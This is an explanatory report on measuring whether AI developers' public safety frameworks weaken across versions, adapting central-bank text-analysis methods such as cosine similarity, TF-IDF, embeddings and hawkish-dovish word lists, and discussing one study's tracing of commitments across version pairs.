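# Measuring drift in AI developers' public safety commitments through text analysis

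## Safety frameworks, central bank statements and what drift means

A safety framework is an AI developer's public policy on catastrophic risk. It describes which dangerous abilities the developer will test its models for, what protections it will add if a model has them, and when it will hold a model back. Developers revise these documents, and a small change in wording can weaken a commitment, such as replacing "will" with "may" or removing a deadline. Economists have long studied similar changes in central bank statements about interest rates, which investors read for small shifts in wording, and researchers have built methods for measuring those shifts. In principle, the same methods could show whether an AI developer's commitments are getting firmer or looser.

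### The frameworks and their if-then form

The idea of a safety framework came from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks that followed side by side. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced the first of them, its Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023 (Anthropic, 2023). According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed in the 2023 version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Anthropic also expected to revise the policy, and in the opening lines of version 1.0 it described a public commitment to a framework that "will evolve over time" (Anthropic, 2023).

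Other companies followed after the AI Seoul Summit of May 2024, where the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen firms had agreed to voluntary pledges. The text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each signatory to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France, and to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. If no mitigation can keep a model's risks below the thresholds, the signatory agrees not to develop or deploy it. Signatories may change their approaches as the science develops, but they agree to disclose any changes publicly and give their reasons. The text sets no format or deadline for these disclosures.

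Four more companies have since signed. By December 2025 METR counted twelve developers with a published framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, collected every public version from all twelve and found that only seven developers had at least two labelled versions to compare. Anthropic had nine, xAI five and Google DeepMind four, while OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Naver had two each. That makes nineteen version pairs (two consecutive versions of the same framework), eight of them Anthropic's. By the dates in METR's *Published company policies*, Anthropic took thirteen months between its first and second versions, but released four versions between February and May 2026. A fifth, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July.

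Most frameworks rest on a conditional rule. Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) gives the general form: if a model has capability X, risk mitigations Y must be in place, and the developer will delay deployment or development if it needs time to prepare them. In the paper's detailed example, a model can advise a malicious person well enough to give that person a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The developer may then deploy the model only in ways that would reliably defeat a determined attempt to extract such advice. It must also store the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot meet both conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it.

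A developer can loosen a rule of this kind in several ways. It can raise the level of capability that triggers the rule, require a weaker safeguard, or soften what happens when the safeguard is not ready. It can also change how it tests for that capability. The Carnegie Endowment explains that developers cannot run the real experiment, which would involve people making weapons, so they use easier substitute tasks and may leave a buffer by acting when the results suggest that the dangerous capability is near. A smaller buffer would weaken the commitment even if the description of the threshold did not change.

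Some frameworks lack part of the conditional structure. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve, conditions for halting deployment in nine and conditions for halting development in eight. Google DeepMind's first framework listed thresholds and possible safeguards, but the company was to match safeguards to thresholds case by case. All twelve include some provision for revising them.

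### What the law requires when a framework changes

California's Senate Bill 53 has regulated how developers revise their safety frameworks since 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the revision rules apply to "large frontier developers", meaning companies that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must review their frameworks at least once a year and, within 30 days of making a "material modification", publish the modified framework and a justification. The statute does not define a material modification, as Zhu points out, so the developer is the first to judge whether a change must be published.

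*The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission, 2025) describes the EU's code as a voluntary tool that companies can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Six of the twelve developers have signed the whole code (Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI), and xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter, reproduced in *Safety & Security Chapter* (Future of Life Institute), requires every framework update to include a changelog that describes how and why the framework has changed, with a version number and a date. The developer must also give the EU's AI Office unredacted access to the update within five business days of confirming it.

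The European duty is stricter about content, since it covers how the document changed as well as why. But the public may see less of the result. The AI Office receives the whole framework, while the code requires signatories to publish only a summarised version, and only as far as is necessary to assess or mitigate the risks. Zhu argues that neither regime requires a developer to identify each commitment it has altered. A company could justify its changes honestly and thoroughly and still leave readers to find many of them for themselves.

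### How investors read a central bank

Central bankers publish far more often. The policy committees of the European Central Bank (ECB) and the US Federal Reserve each hold eight scheduled meetings a year. After each meeting, the committee announces and explains its interest rate decision in a statement, and the head of the bank takes questions at a press conference. Between meetings, the banks release minutes, and officials give speeches and testify to lawmakers. Members of the Federal Reserve's committee also publish their own interest rate forecasts in a chart called the dot plot.

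Economists call a central bank communication hawkish if it leans towards higher interest rates and dovish if it leans towards lower ones. The reaction function is the pattern by which policymakers adjust rates as inflation, employment and growth change. Investors need to understand it to predict next year's rate, and policymakers' statements are among the best evidence they have about it.

Investors compare each central bank statement with the last one because market prices already reflect what they expected. *How words guide markets* (Bouscasse, Kapp and colleagues, 2023), an analysis on the ECB's blog, therefore uses the change in tone between meetings as a stand-in for news. When the ECB began raising rates in July 2022, the rise itself gave investors little new information because the bank had announced it in June. In February 2023 the bank raised rates by half a percentage point and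 its tone on policy became slightly more hawkish, yet market interest rates fell during the press conference. *How words guide markets* suggests that investors focused on a remark that inflation risks "have also become more balanced" and on a promise to evaluate the path of policy in March, and concluded that the rises would soon slow.

There is some evidence that a central bank's tone can signal its decisions early. Bouscasse and colleagues found that the Federal Reserve's overall tone turned increasingly hawkish around early 2021 and the ECB's around the middle of that year, in each case about a year before rates began to rise. This evidence comes from only one inflationary episode, seen in hindsight. The market evidence is mixed. Short-term rates tended to follow changes in the ECB's policy tone once it had started raising rates, but the study found no consistent relationship for the Federal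 Reserve. A tone score is therefore a rough guide to how informed readers will interpret a text, even in the field where these methods developed.

### How far the comparison holds

The parallel with AI developers has three parts.

| Central bank | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Interest rate decision | Decision to release, restrict or pause a model |
| Reaction function: how rates respond to the economy | Threshold-and-safeguard rule: how protections respond to test results |
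| Post-meeting statement | Framework version |

The analogy between safety frameworks and central bank statements is loose in several respects. Central bank committees publish on a fixed calendar, whereas developers revise their frameworks when they choose, and four of the seven that have revised at all have done so only once. An interest rate is a single public number, while release decisions have no common scale and outsiders may never hear about a model that a company held back. A post-meeting statement explains a decision just taken, but a framework governs decisions about models that may not exist yet. Traders revalue interest rate contracts within minutes of a statement, but no market prices safety commitments as directly. A central bank that turns dovish because inflation has fallen breaks no promise, whereas a developer that loosens a commitment may be taking one back. Research on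 forward guidance (central banks' statements about their own future policy) distinguishes these cases as Delphic forecasts and Odyssean promises.

Because forecasts differ from promises, the same change in a score means different things for central bank statements and safety frameworks. A dovish turn mostly reflects the economy and the committee's view of it. A looser safety framework might reflect new information about risk, but it also changes what the public can hold the company to.

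### Drift and its three properties

Drift is the accumulated direction of material changes across successive versions of a framework. The unit of analysis is the commitment, which Zhu defines as a statement committing the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A change is material if it alters the commitment's scope, threshold or trigger, responsible actor, strength of obligation, what the developer will disclose, or the consequence that follows. Rewording that changes none of these is not material, however extensive. A material change that makes a commitment less binding is a weakening, and this includes deleting the commitment or moving it to another document. A single weakening is little evidence of drift, since the developer may have tightened something else in the same revision or may restore the commitment in the next.

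Drift towards weaker commitments is not in itself evidence of bad faith. Several developers reserved from the start the right to relax their rules. In the passages that METR collected, Microsoft acknowledges that scientific advances may "remove the need for existing requirements", and Magic says it may raise a capability threshold if public evidence shows that more capable models are safe. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) argue in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* that, without changelogs and reasons, outsiders cannot easily tell legitimate adaptation from a lowering of standards. Zhu's finding that 75% of traced changes weaken or remove a commitment therefore describes which way the texts moved, but a comparison of wording cannot establish whether the developers had good reasons for the changes.

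A single number for drift would leave out a lot, because developers can change at least three properties of a commitment separately. Direction is whether the text leans towards more caution or less, and it is the closest equivalent of hawkish and dovish in central bank statements. Adding a test or lowering a threshold is a move towards more caution, while dropping a safeguard is a move towards less. Hedging is the use of words that lower the writer's certainty or obligation, such as "where appropriate" or "we expect". Obligation strength is how firmly the sentence binds its author, which depends mainly on the verb. "Must" and "will" are the strongest, followed in order by "intend to", "may" and "recommend".

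An invented pair of sentences shows how these can come apart:

> Earlier version: "We will test every new model for cyberattack skills before release."
>
> Later version: "Where feasible, we will test every new model for cyberattack skills before release and every three months afterwards."

The direction has moved towards caution, since the developer now describes repeated testing. Hedging has increased, because "where feasible" lets the company skip any test, including the one it previously promised without conditions. Obligation strength is unchanged, because both versions use "will". A method that counted cautious language would therefore record an improvement, one that counted hedges a decline, and one that looked only at verbs no change. Zhu's rule is to code a commitment that moves both ways as weakened and flag it as mixed. That seems a sensible default for a promise, though it loses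 the information that testing became more frequent on paper.

The same combination occurs in real frameworks. In a passage that METR quotes, OpenAI says that it "will" work with third parties to evaluate its models independently, but only if it deems that a deployment warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". The verb is firm, but the conditions leave nearly everything to the company. Stelling and colleagues found that most developers use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for significant actions, including pausing development. A law like California's, with fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework, gives lawyers a reason to add more such phrases. The properties sometimes overlap. "May" is both a hedge and a weak term of obligation, so anyone who scores hedging and obligation separately has to decide where to count it,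 or one edit will register twice.

### What already exists

The existing literature offers grades, logs and counts of changes. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. They also list earlier ratings, including the AI Safety Index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit. That index is a set of grades rather than a measure of tone. Such a grade describes a single version. Grading each new version would give a crude measure of change, limited to what the criteria cover.

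Zhu names the Midas Project's AI Policy Watchtower as an example of work that follows documents over time. The Midas Project, a nonprofit, uses it to log edits to AI companies' policies, including unannounced ones, but does not turn the edits into a measure. Neither Zhu's survey of the literature nor that of Stelling and colleagues lists a net tone index for AI developers like those used for central banks. Such an index subtracts signals in one direction from signals in the other and divides by a total for each document. The nearest published equivalent is Zhu's own tally of strengthened and weakened commitments, but Zhu produced it by tracing every commitment in one version to its counterpart in the next.

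## Comparing one version of a framework with the next

The simplest way to compare two versions of a framework is to calculate how much of the wording changed. Economists who study central bank statements usually do this with cosine similarity, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely the words in two documents match. A computer can calculate it in seconds, so researchers can use it to decide which revisions to read closely. But it doesn't measure whether a commitment became firmer or looser, and it can stay close to 1 when a developer makes a serious change. A researcher has to trace each commitment from one version to the next to find out whether a framework has weakened.

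### Counting words

To calculate cosine similarity, a researcher lists every distinct word in the two documents and counts how often each one occurs. If word i occurs aᵢ times in the earlier document and bᵢ times in the later one, then:

> similarity = Σ aᵢbᵢ ÷ (√Σ aᵢ² × √Σ bᵢ²)

The top of the fraction is large when the same words are frequent in both documents. The bottom adjusts for length, so a file containing the same document twice would still match the original perfectly. Documents that use the same words in the same proportions score 1, and documents with no words in common score 0.

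The hypothetical commitment "We will test every new model for cyberattack skills before release" has eleven words, each used once. If the developer changes "will" to "may", ten words still match. The top of the fraction is 10, the bottom is √11 × √11 = 11, and the similarity is 0.91. If the developer instead keeps the promise but rewords it as "Before release, we will evaluate each new model for hacking ability", only seven words match the original, and the similarity falls to 0.64. Measured as distance from 1, the harmless rewording is four times as large a change as the edit that makes testing optional.

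Such edits are even harder to detect in longer documents. Suppose a framework uses "will" 60 times and "may" 20 times, and the squared counts of its other words add up to 100,000. (Using "the" 250 times would contribute 62,500 of that.) If the developer changes every "will" to "may", the top of the fraction is 100,000 + (60 × 0) + (20 × 80) = 101,600. The bottom is √104,000 × √106,400, or about 105,193, so the similarity is 0.97. If the developer changed only one "will", the similarity would be 0.99999.

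Word order has no effect on the result either. "We will test the model before we release it" and "We will release the model before we test it" contain exactly the same words, so their similarity is 1.

### Similarity in central bank statements

*Hanging on every word* (Acosta and Meade, 2015) applied the formula to 126 statements that the Federal Reserve's policy committee issued between May 1999 and December 2014. Consecutive statements had an average similarity of 0.93. The imaginary framework in which every "will" became "may" would therefore look more stable than a typical pair of Federal Reserve statements.

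Much of that 0.93 comes from words that any two statements would share. Acosta and Meade therefore removed common words, dates and numbers, joined phrases such as "federal funds rate" into single terms, and reduced words to their stems so that "increased" and "increasing" counted as the same term. They then multiplied each term's count by ln(n/nᵢ), where n is the number of statements and nᵢ is the number containing the term. This weighting, called TF-IDF, gives rare terms more influence. "Inflation" appears in 114 of the 126 statements and has a weight of 0.1, while a term that appears in only one has a weight of 4.8.

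Text preparation and weighting can greatly change the measured similarity, as they did for the statement of December 2008. The committee had just cut its target for interest rates to between 0 and 0.25%, and it added a long paragraph about its balance sheet and asset purchases. The raw similarity to the previous statement was about 0.8. It fell to about 0.5 after the text preparation and to almost 0.1 after the weighting, the lowest value in the sample, because the weighting gave more influence to unusual terms such as "sheet", from "balance sheet".

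The same steps could hide changes in the strength of a safety framework's commitments. Standard lists of common words often include "will", so the preparation would delete it. The weighting would have a similar effect, because it gives a word that appears in every document a weight of ln(1), which is zero. If every version of a framework contains both "will" and "may" at least once, a developer could change 59 of 60 "wills" to "mays" without changing the weighted similarity.

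Removing numbers is also risky. Acosta and Meade note that some numbers, such as the target interest rate, may be worth keeping, and in a safety framework a number may be the threshold itself. Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework described one threshold as AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". According to Zhu, version 3.0 changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates". Removing the numbers would leave little sign of this change beyond the new word "historical".

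Similarity between successive texts matters to the people who read central bank statements. Ehrmann and Talmi (2016), in *Starting from a blank page*, studied 110 press releases in which the Bank of Canada announced interest rate decisions between 2001 and 2015. For some years the bank's staff made only marginal edits to parts of the previous release, but Stephen Poloz, governor at the end of the period, preferred to start afresh. The weighted similarity between consecutive releases averaged 0.44 and ranged from 0.21 to 0.77. After controlling for the tone of each release and any surprise in the decision, Ehrmann and Talmi found that one-year government bond yields were less volatile when a release resembled the one before.

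Changes had a much larger effect when they broke a run of repeated wording. The bank sometimes repeated the final paragraph of a release word for word, and when it changed the paragraph, it tended to change a lot. Ehrmann and Talmi found that volatility was about four times as sensitive to similarity if the previous release's final paragraph was a near-copy of the one before it. Converted from the model's logarithmic scale, their coefficients imply that replacing an identical paragraph with one that shares no words multiplies the variance of yields by about 7.7 after a near-copy and by about 1.7 otherwise. They attribute this to investors getting used to small updates and then struggling to interpret a substantial rewrite. In the version published in 2020, they add that markets adjust to each central bank's drafting practice.

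Likewise, Handlan (2022) found that when consecutive Federal Reserve statements were less similar, expectations of future interest rates varied more around the announcement.

Safety frameworks have no market price, so the same test can't be run on them, but Anthropic's revisions follow a similar pattern. The company made two smaller revisions in spring 2025, listing the changes in one and marking every edit in the other. Its largest revision, version 3.0, followed in February 2026 without a marked copy. If readers of frameworks behave like bond traders, they would find that kind of revision the hardest to interpret.

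### Comparing meanings instead of words

Counting words also fails when two passages express the same idea in different words. Researchers can reduce this problem with an embedding model, which is trained to convert passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. They then apply the cosine formula to these lists instead of to word counts.

Doh, Song and Yang (2020), in *Deciphering Federal Reserve Communication via Text Analysis of Alternative FOMC Statements*, use everyday questions to illustrate the advantage of an embedding model over weighted word counts. "How old are you?" and "What is your age?" have a similarity of 0 by word counts and 0.91 with the model. "How old are you?" and "How are you?" score 0.78 by word counts and 0.28 with the model.

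Sentences with opposite meanings can still get high similarity scores. Doh and colleagues compared a sentence announcing that the Federal Reserve would raise its target rate by a quarter of a percentage point with one announcing that it would lower the rate by the same amount, and the model gave the pair a similarity of 0.92. They then trained the model further on sentences containing numbers, which put the rate decisions in the right order of distance but left the similarity of every pair above 0.99. An unmodified model would probably do no better at distinguishing a developer that raised a capability threshold from one that lowered it.

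Similarity by itself therefore cannot give the direction of a change. Doh and colleagues recover the direction with documents that few other institutions produce. Before each meeting, Federal Reserve staff prepare alternative drafts of the statement, including one more dovish and one more hawkish than the main draft, and the bank makes them public after five years. The researchers calculate the tone of the final statement from its position between the two:

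> tone = (similarity to hawkish draft − similarity to dovish draft) ÷ (1 − similarity between the two drafts)

The result usually falls between −1 (the dovish draft) and +1 (the hawkish draft). Multiplying it by the statement's novelty (1 minus its similarity to the previous statement) gives the committee's policy stance. A statement that repeats the last one almost word for word therefore has a stance near zero, however hawkish it is.

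The drafts can also be used to estimate how much small differences in wording matter. In December 2016 the Federal Reserve said that it expected "only gradual increases" in interest rates, while the hawkish draft referred to "additional gradual increases". Stock prices rose slightly, but the 2022 version of the paper estimates that they would have fallen by 1.1% if the bank had released the hawkish draft. This is a model's estimate for an event that never happened, and more than half of the difference comes from the draft's greater novelty rather than its tone.

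AI developers do not publish their rejected drafts. A researcher could write a stricter and a looser version of each commitment and calculate which one the developer's next version is closer to, but the result would depend on how the researcher worded the two versions.

*Financial Market Reactions to the Novelty of Information in FOMC Minutes* (Humann, Kanelis and colleagues, 2026) uses a method that is easier to borrow. The Federal Reserve publishes its minutes about three weeks after each meeting, by which time investors have already read the statement and heard the chair's opening remarks. The researchers matched each paragraph of the minutes with the most similar paragraph in those earlier texts. An exact copy had a novelty of zero wherever it appeared, and a paragraph with only distant matches had a high novelty.

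More novelty was associated with larger market movements, especially in short-term interest rates, but not with whether rates rose or fell. Humann and colleagues found that, for a given amount of novelty, expected interest rates tended to fall when more of the new material was in the committee's discussion and to rise when more of it was in the staff's assessment of the economy.

Paragraph matching suits safety frameworks because developers often reorganise them, and a paragraph that only moves to another section would not count as new. However, comparing each paragraph of the new version with the old version finds additions but misses deletions, because a deleted commitment has no paragraph in the new version to score. The researcher should therefore also look for old paragraphs that have no close match in the new version, and will still need to read the passages that both comparisons find.

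### Tracing each commitment

Zhu did that reading for twelve of the nineteen version pairs. Zhu first collected 43 framework files, including nine that developers had replaced with altered text under the same version label. Zhu also collected companion documents to distinguish commitments that developers had deleted from those they had moved elsewhere.

Each retrieved file has a SHA-256 hash, a string of characters that a computer calculates from the file's contents. Changing even a comma produces a different hash, so anyone can compare hashes to check that they are reading the same file as Zhu and to detect whether a developer has replaced it with a different version. The comparison doesn't show what changed or whether the change matters.

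The next step is to list the commitments in the earlier version. Under Zhu's rules, a sentence counts as a commitment only if the developer is its grammatical subject and it either contains a verb such as "will", "intend" or "may" or describes a standing practice in the present tense. The list includes conditional promises but excludes definitions, descriptions of risks and other people's obligations.

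For each commitment, the coder looks for the passage in the later version that governs the same matter. New wording, a new number or a move to another section does not break the link. The coder then searches the later version for commitments that have no predecessor. Every commitment receives one of six outcomes:

| Outcome | What happened to the commitment |
|---|---|
| Retained | Nothing material changed |
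| Strengthened | It binds the developer more in at least one respect, and less in none |
| Weakened | It binds the developer less in at least one respect, even if more in another |
| Removed | It has no counterpart in the later version |
| Relocated | It survives only in a companion document or among non-binding recommendations |
| Added | It has no predecessor in the earlier version |

The coder checks six dimensions to separate material changes from rewording. The examples below come from the frameworks, except the disclosure example, which is invented.

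| Dimension | Example |
|---|---|
| Scope | Meta deleted "match or" from a phrase about models that match or exceed the leading ones |
| Threshold or trigger | Google DeepMind removed "2x" from its definition of accelerated AI progress |
| Actor | xAI replaced a commitment to have outsiders try to break its safeguards |
| Obligation strength | A safety case that "will be updated" became one that "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
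| Disclosure | "We will publish our test results" becomes "We will share our test results with regulators" |
| Consequence | Meta changed "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" |

Most of the material changes in the collection are to scope, actor or consequence. Zhu considered coding only the strength of the verbs (for example, whether "will" became "may"), which would have been much simpler but would have missed these changes.

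Some coding decisions depend on small differences in wording. If a developer drops an item from a list that begins with "including", Zhu treats the change as material, because the developer had guaranteed to cover everything it named. If the list begins with "for example", the item was only an illustration, and dropping it doesn't change the rule. Other coders might decide these cases differently. Language models did much of the coding, and no human other than Zhu coded the texts independently.

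### Small edits and material changes

Tracing can find fewer changes than a count of edits, as it did for Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy from version 3.0 to 3.1. Zhu traced this revision separately from the twelve main pairs. Anthropic published a redline, a copy with every textual change marked, which contains fifteen edits. Six are editorial, including a new version number, a new date and two one-word insertions. The other nine produce five material changes, because several edits can alter the same commitment.

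Of the 61 commitments in the comparison, 56 were unchanged, four became weaker, none became stronger and one was new. A similarity score for the two versions would be very close to 1, and a reader might reasonably take the revision for routine editing. The redline shows the edits, but someone still has to decide which ones matter and whether they strengthen or weaken the commitments. For two of the five changes, Anthropic did not state the direction in anything it published.

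Zhu found nine files that seven developers had replaced without a new version label. The changes range from spelling corrections to real alterations of policy. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname. Microsoft fixed rendering errors that had turned "low or" into "lor" and cut off the end of "threshold". A word count would register Microsoft's fixes as changes in vocabulary, although the company's commitments stayed the same.

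Meta's replacement file was the only one with material changes. Meta had published version 1.1 of its framework on 3 February 2025, and by 28 March it had replaced the file without changing the version number. In the statement of what the framework covers, Meta deleted the words "most advanced" and "match or", so that the text referred only to models that exceed the capabilities of existing ones. In the condition for withholding a model, it replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario".

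The same file contained many differences that Zhu judged immaterial, such as American spellings and the renaming of "internal deployment" as "closed deployment". Meta also changed an "i.e." to an "e.g." in its definition of a catastrophic outcome, which turned a complete list into a set of examples. Zhu coded this as immaterial too, but a stricter reader could argue that it loosened the definition.

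### Which way the commitments moved

Across the twelve main pairs, Zhu found 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of them, or 75%, the developer weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The 95% confidence interval is 70% to 80%, which probably understates the uncertainty because the calculation treats the changes as independent. A single decision to restructure a framework can alter dozens of commitments at once, and two Anthropic revisions account for 117 of the 306 changes.

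The pattern does not depend on any one company. The share of weakenings falls to 67% without Anthropic and rises to 78% without Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. The pattern also does not depend on how relocated commitments are treated, as there were only eight. Leaving out changes that moved in both directions lowers the share to 70%. Weakenings are the majority in nine of the twelve pairs. The exceptions are Google DeepMind's revision from version 3.0 to 3.1 (38%), Meta's only labelled revision (46%) and xAI's revision of December 2025 (one of four changes).

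The 75% covers only commitments that changed. Across all pairs of versions, the commitments that Zhu traced from the earlier version total 536. Developers weakened, removed or relocated about 43% of them, strengthened about 14% and left the remaining 43% materially unchanged. A commitment that went through several revisions is counted once for each revision.

They also leave out the 173 commitments that developers added, and the overall result depends on how these are counted. Zhu does not report a net balance (strengthenings minus weakenings, divided by the total), but the paper's table of version pairs lists 77 strengthenings, 230 weakenings (including removals and relocations) and 173 additions. Without the additions, the balance is (77 − 230) ÷ 307 = −0.50. If each addition counts as a strengthening, it is (77 + 173 − 230) ÷ 480 = +0.04. Another table in the paper implies one fewer strengthening,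 which is why the total here is 307 instead of 306, but the difference is too small to affect either result.

The same calculation for each developer shows where the choice matters:

| Developer | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | Added | Balance without additions | Balance with additions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 30 | 2 | 10 | −0.88 | −0.43 |
| Anthropic | 103 | 14 | 48 | −0.76 | −0.25 |
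| Naver | 11 | 4 | 9 | −0.47 | +0.08 |
| Microsoft | 9 | 4 | 8 | −0.38 | +0.14 |
| xAI | 43 | 23 | 22 | −0.30 | +0.02 |
| Google DeepMind | 23 | 17 | 19 | −0.15 | +0.22 |
| Meta | 11 | 13 | 57 | +0.08 | +0.73 |
| All | 230 | 77 | 173 | −0.50 | +0.04 |

The balance is negative for OpenAI and Anthropic and positive for Meta, whether or not additions are counted. For the other four developers, the sign depends on whether additions are counted. Naver's figure is the least reliable because its 2024 framework is publicly available only as an English summary, and some of the apparent additions may already have been in the full document.

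A comparison can reasonably count additions, because a new promise gives the public something else to hold the company to. If new promises were left out, a developer would get a lower score for replacing a few old rules with a better set. But counting additions in full favours longer documents. A developer could delete a promise to withhold dangerous models, add two promises to review its documents, and end up with a higher score.

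Additions also make the balance more sensitive to how the coder matches passages. Suppose a developer replaces a firm promise with a vague one. If the coder treats the vague promise as the counterpart of the firm one, they record one weakening. If they see no connection, they record a removal and an addition, which cancel out in the balance.

The first version of OpenAI's framework promised to "continue to enable external research and government access", and the second contains only a discretionary clause about third-party evaluation. Zhu initially coded the promise as removed, then as weakened after deciding that the discretionary clause was its counterpart. Publishing the balance both with and without additions, as in the table, at least lets readers see how much the balance depends on such choices.

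A negative balance also doesn't necessarily mean that a company has become less careful. Stelling and colleagues, who compared successive versions of the xAI and Google DeepMind frameworks, point out that a developer might strengthen its internal processes while simplifying the public document. The reverse could also happen, so a positive balance is no better evidence of what the company does internally.

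Any such tally is also weak because it counts every change equally. Meta has the highest balance in the table, yet its revision contains one of the most consequential changes in the collection. In version 1.1, Meta's rule for a model that reached its "high" risk threshold was "Do not release". Version 2, published in April 2026, changed the rule to "Deploy with mitigations". Meta may now deploy such a model if it has strong additional evidence that its safeguards can withstand attack and reduce the risk to a moderate level or lower.

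The practical effect of this change is debatable. Under the earlier version, Meta also had to reduce the risk to moderate levels, which suggests that it might eventually have released the model anyway. Zhu coded the change as a weakening but flagged it as mixed because the later version is more explicit about the evidence required. Meta announced the change in its changelog. In the tally, it counts as one of 81 material changes in that revision, and any one of the 57 additions offsets it.

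## Scoring direction with word lists

Tracing every commitment by hand shows which way each one moved, but it requires a close reading of every version. Economists usually get a quicker estimate of direction from a word list, also called a dictionary or lexicon. They decide in advance which words indicate higher interest rates and which indicate lower ones, count both kinds in a document, and calculate the balance. Most of the difficulty is in choosing the words, but anyone who uses the same list and counting rules will get the same score.

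### Building an index from pairs of words

Apel and Grimaldi (2012), in *The Information Content of Central Bank Minutes*, made one of the most commonly used lists to test whether the minutes of Sweden's central bank helped predict its later interest rate decisions. They counted nouns together with their modifiers because a single word such as "higher" doesn't show which way rates are likely to move. Higher inflation is a reason to raise rates, while higher unemployment is a reason to cut them.

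The first step is to choose nouns that matter to the policymaker. Rutkowska and Szyszko (2024), in *Dictionary-based sentiment analysis of monetary policy communication*, list the eleven terms that Apel and Grimaldi used: inflation, price, wage, oil price, cyclical position, growth, development, employment, unemployment, recovery and cost. The second step is to choose modifiers to pair with the nouns. "Increasing", "fast", "strong" and "high" make a pair hawkish, while "decreasing", "slow", "weak" and "low" make it dovish. For unemployment, the directions reverse.

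The third step is to count the pairs. Apel, Grimaldi and Hull (2019), in *How Much Information Do Monetary Policy Committees Disclose?*, extended the list for documents from the US Federal Reserve. They counted a pair if the noun and modifier were in the same sentence with no more than seven words between them, so "expect inflation to be lower" counts in the same way as "lower inflation". The last step is to normalise the counts so that long and short documents are comparable:

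> net hawkishness = 1 + (hawkish pairs − dovish pairs) ÷ (hawkish pairs + dovish pairs)

The index runs from 0 (every pair is dovish) to 2 (every pair is hawkish). Minutes with 12 hawkish pairs and 4 dovish ones would score 1 + (12 − 4) ÷ 16 = 1.5. Other researchers often leave out the added 1, which gives a scale from −1 to +1.

Apel and Grimaldi found that their measure helped to predict the Swedish central bank's decisions. Apel and colleagues compared the Federal Reserve's edited minutes with the full transcripts of the same meetings, which the Fed releases five years later. When the transcripts were more hawkish by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation), the probability of tighter policy was 14 percentage points higher. The minutes also predicted policy, but not to a statistically significant degree once the researchers included the transcripts. Editing had evidently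 removed some of the useful information. Safety frameworks are also edited documents, and developers do not publish transcripts of the discussions behind them.

### Finding a phrase's direction in other texts

Even with a simple scheme, the researcher's judgement can affect the result. *Measuring Central Bank Communication* (Lucca and Trebbi, 2009) gives the example of "Inflation pressures seem likely to moderate over time". One reader might call this neutral, while another might call it dovish because it implies weaker demand. Lucca and Trebbi therefore estimated each phrase's direction from how often it appeared alongside the words "hawkish" and "dovish" on the web.

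Their starting point is pointwise mutual information (PMI), a measure of whether two expressions occur together more often than chance would predict. For a phrase x:

> PMI(x, hawkish) = log [Pr(x and hawkish) ÷ (Pr(x) × Pr(hawkish))]

Pr stands for the share of documents that contain the expression. If x and "hawkish" were unrelated, the top and bottom of the fraction would be equal and the PMI would be zero. The phrase's score is its PMI with "hawkish" minus its PMI with "dovish". The frequency of x itself cancels out, and the number of Google results can stand in for the probabilities:

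> score(x) = log [(hits(x and hawkish) × hits(dovish)) ÷ (hits(x and dovish) × hits(hawkish))]

Suppose a phrase appears on 300 pages with "hawkish" and on 100 with "dovish". If the two words are equally common on the web, the score is the natural logarithm of 3, or 1.10. If "hawkish" is twice as common as "dovish", the phrase is more likely to appear with it by chance, so the score falls to the natural logarithm of 1.5, or 0.41.

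Lucca and Trebbi applied this method to 82 Federal Reserve statements from May 1999 to December 2008. "Pressures on inflation have picked up" scored 0.98, and the phrase about moderating pressures scored −0.53. The scale is logarithmic, so the ratio of "hawkish" to "dovish" results was about 4.5 times as high for the first phrase. Whole sentences often produced no results, so the researchers searched for shorter fragments and averaged the scores.

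They also built a second score from news coverage, using 1.3 million sentences published within a day of the Federal Reserve's meetings. They selected sentences about the bank or interest rates, then compared how many contained words such as "hawkish", "tighten" or "hike" with how many contained words such as "dovish", "ease" or "cut":

> score = log (sentences with tightening words ÷ sentences with easing words)

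The change in the score from before an announcement to after it estimates how much the announcement surprised people. A one-standard-deviation rise in this measure went with a rise in the two-year US government bond yield of about 2.5 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point) around the announcement. For the web score based on "hawkish" and "dovish", the increase was about 2 basis points. The shortest-term yields responded mainly to unexpected rate decisions. In a separate model, an unexpected one-standard-deviation rise in the news score preceded an increase in the Federal Reserve's main interest rate that peaked at about 30 basis points a year later.

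The results depended on the choice of words and the period. When Lucca and Trebbi used the longer set of words in their Google searches, the relationship between the score and bond yields was no longer significant and had the wrong sign. They attribute this to words such as "cut" and "raise", which writers use for the decision just taken as well as for future ones. "Hawkish" and "dovish" are more specific, but until the end of 2003 fragments of the statements appeared with them only about five times on average, compared with about 300 times afterwards.

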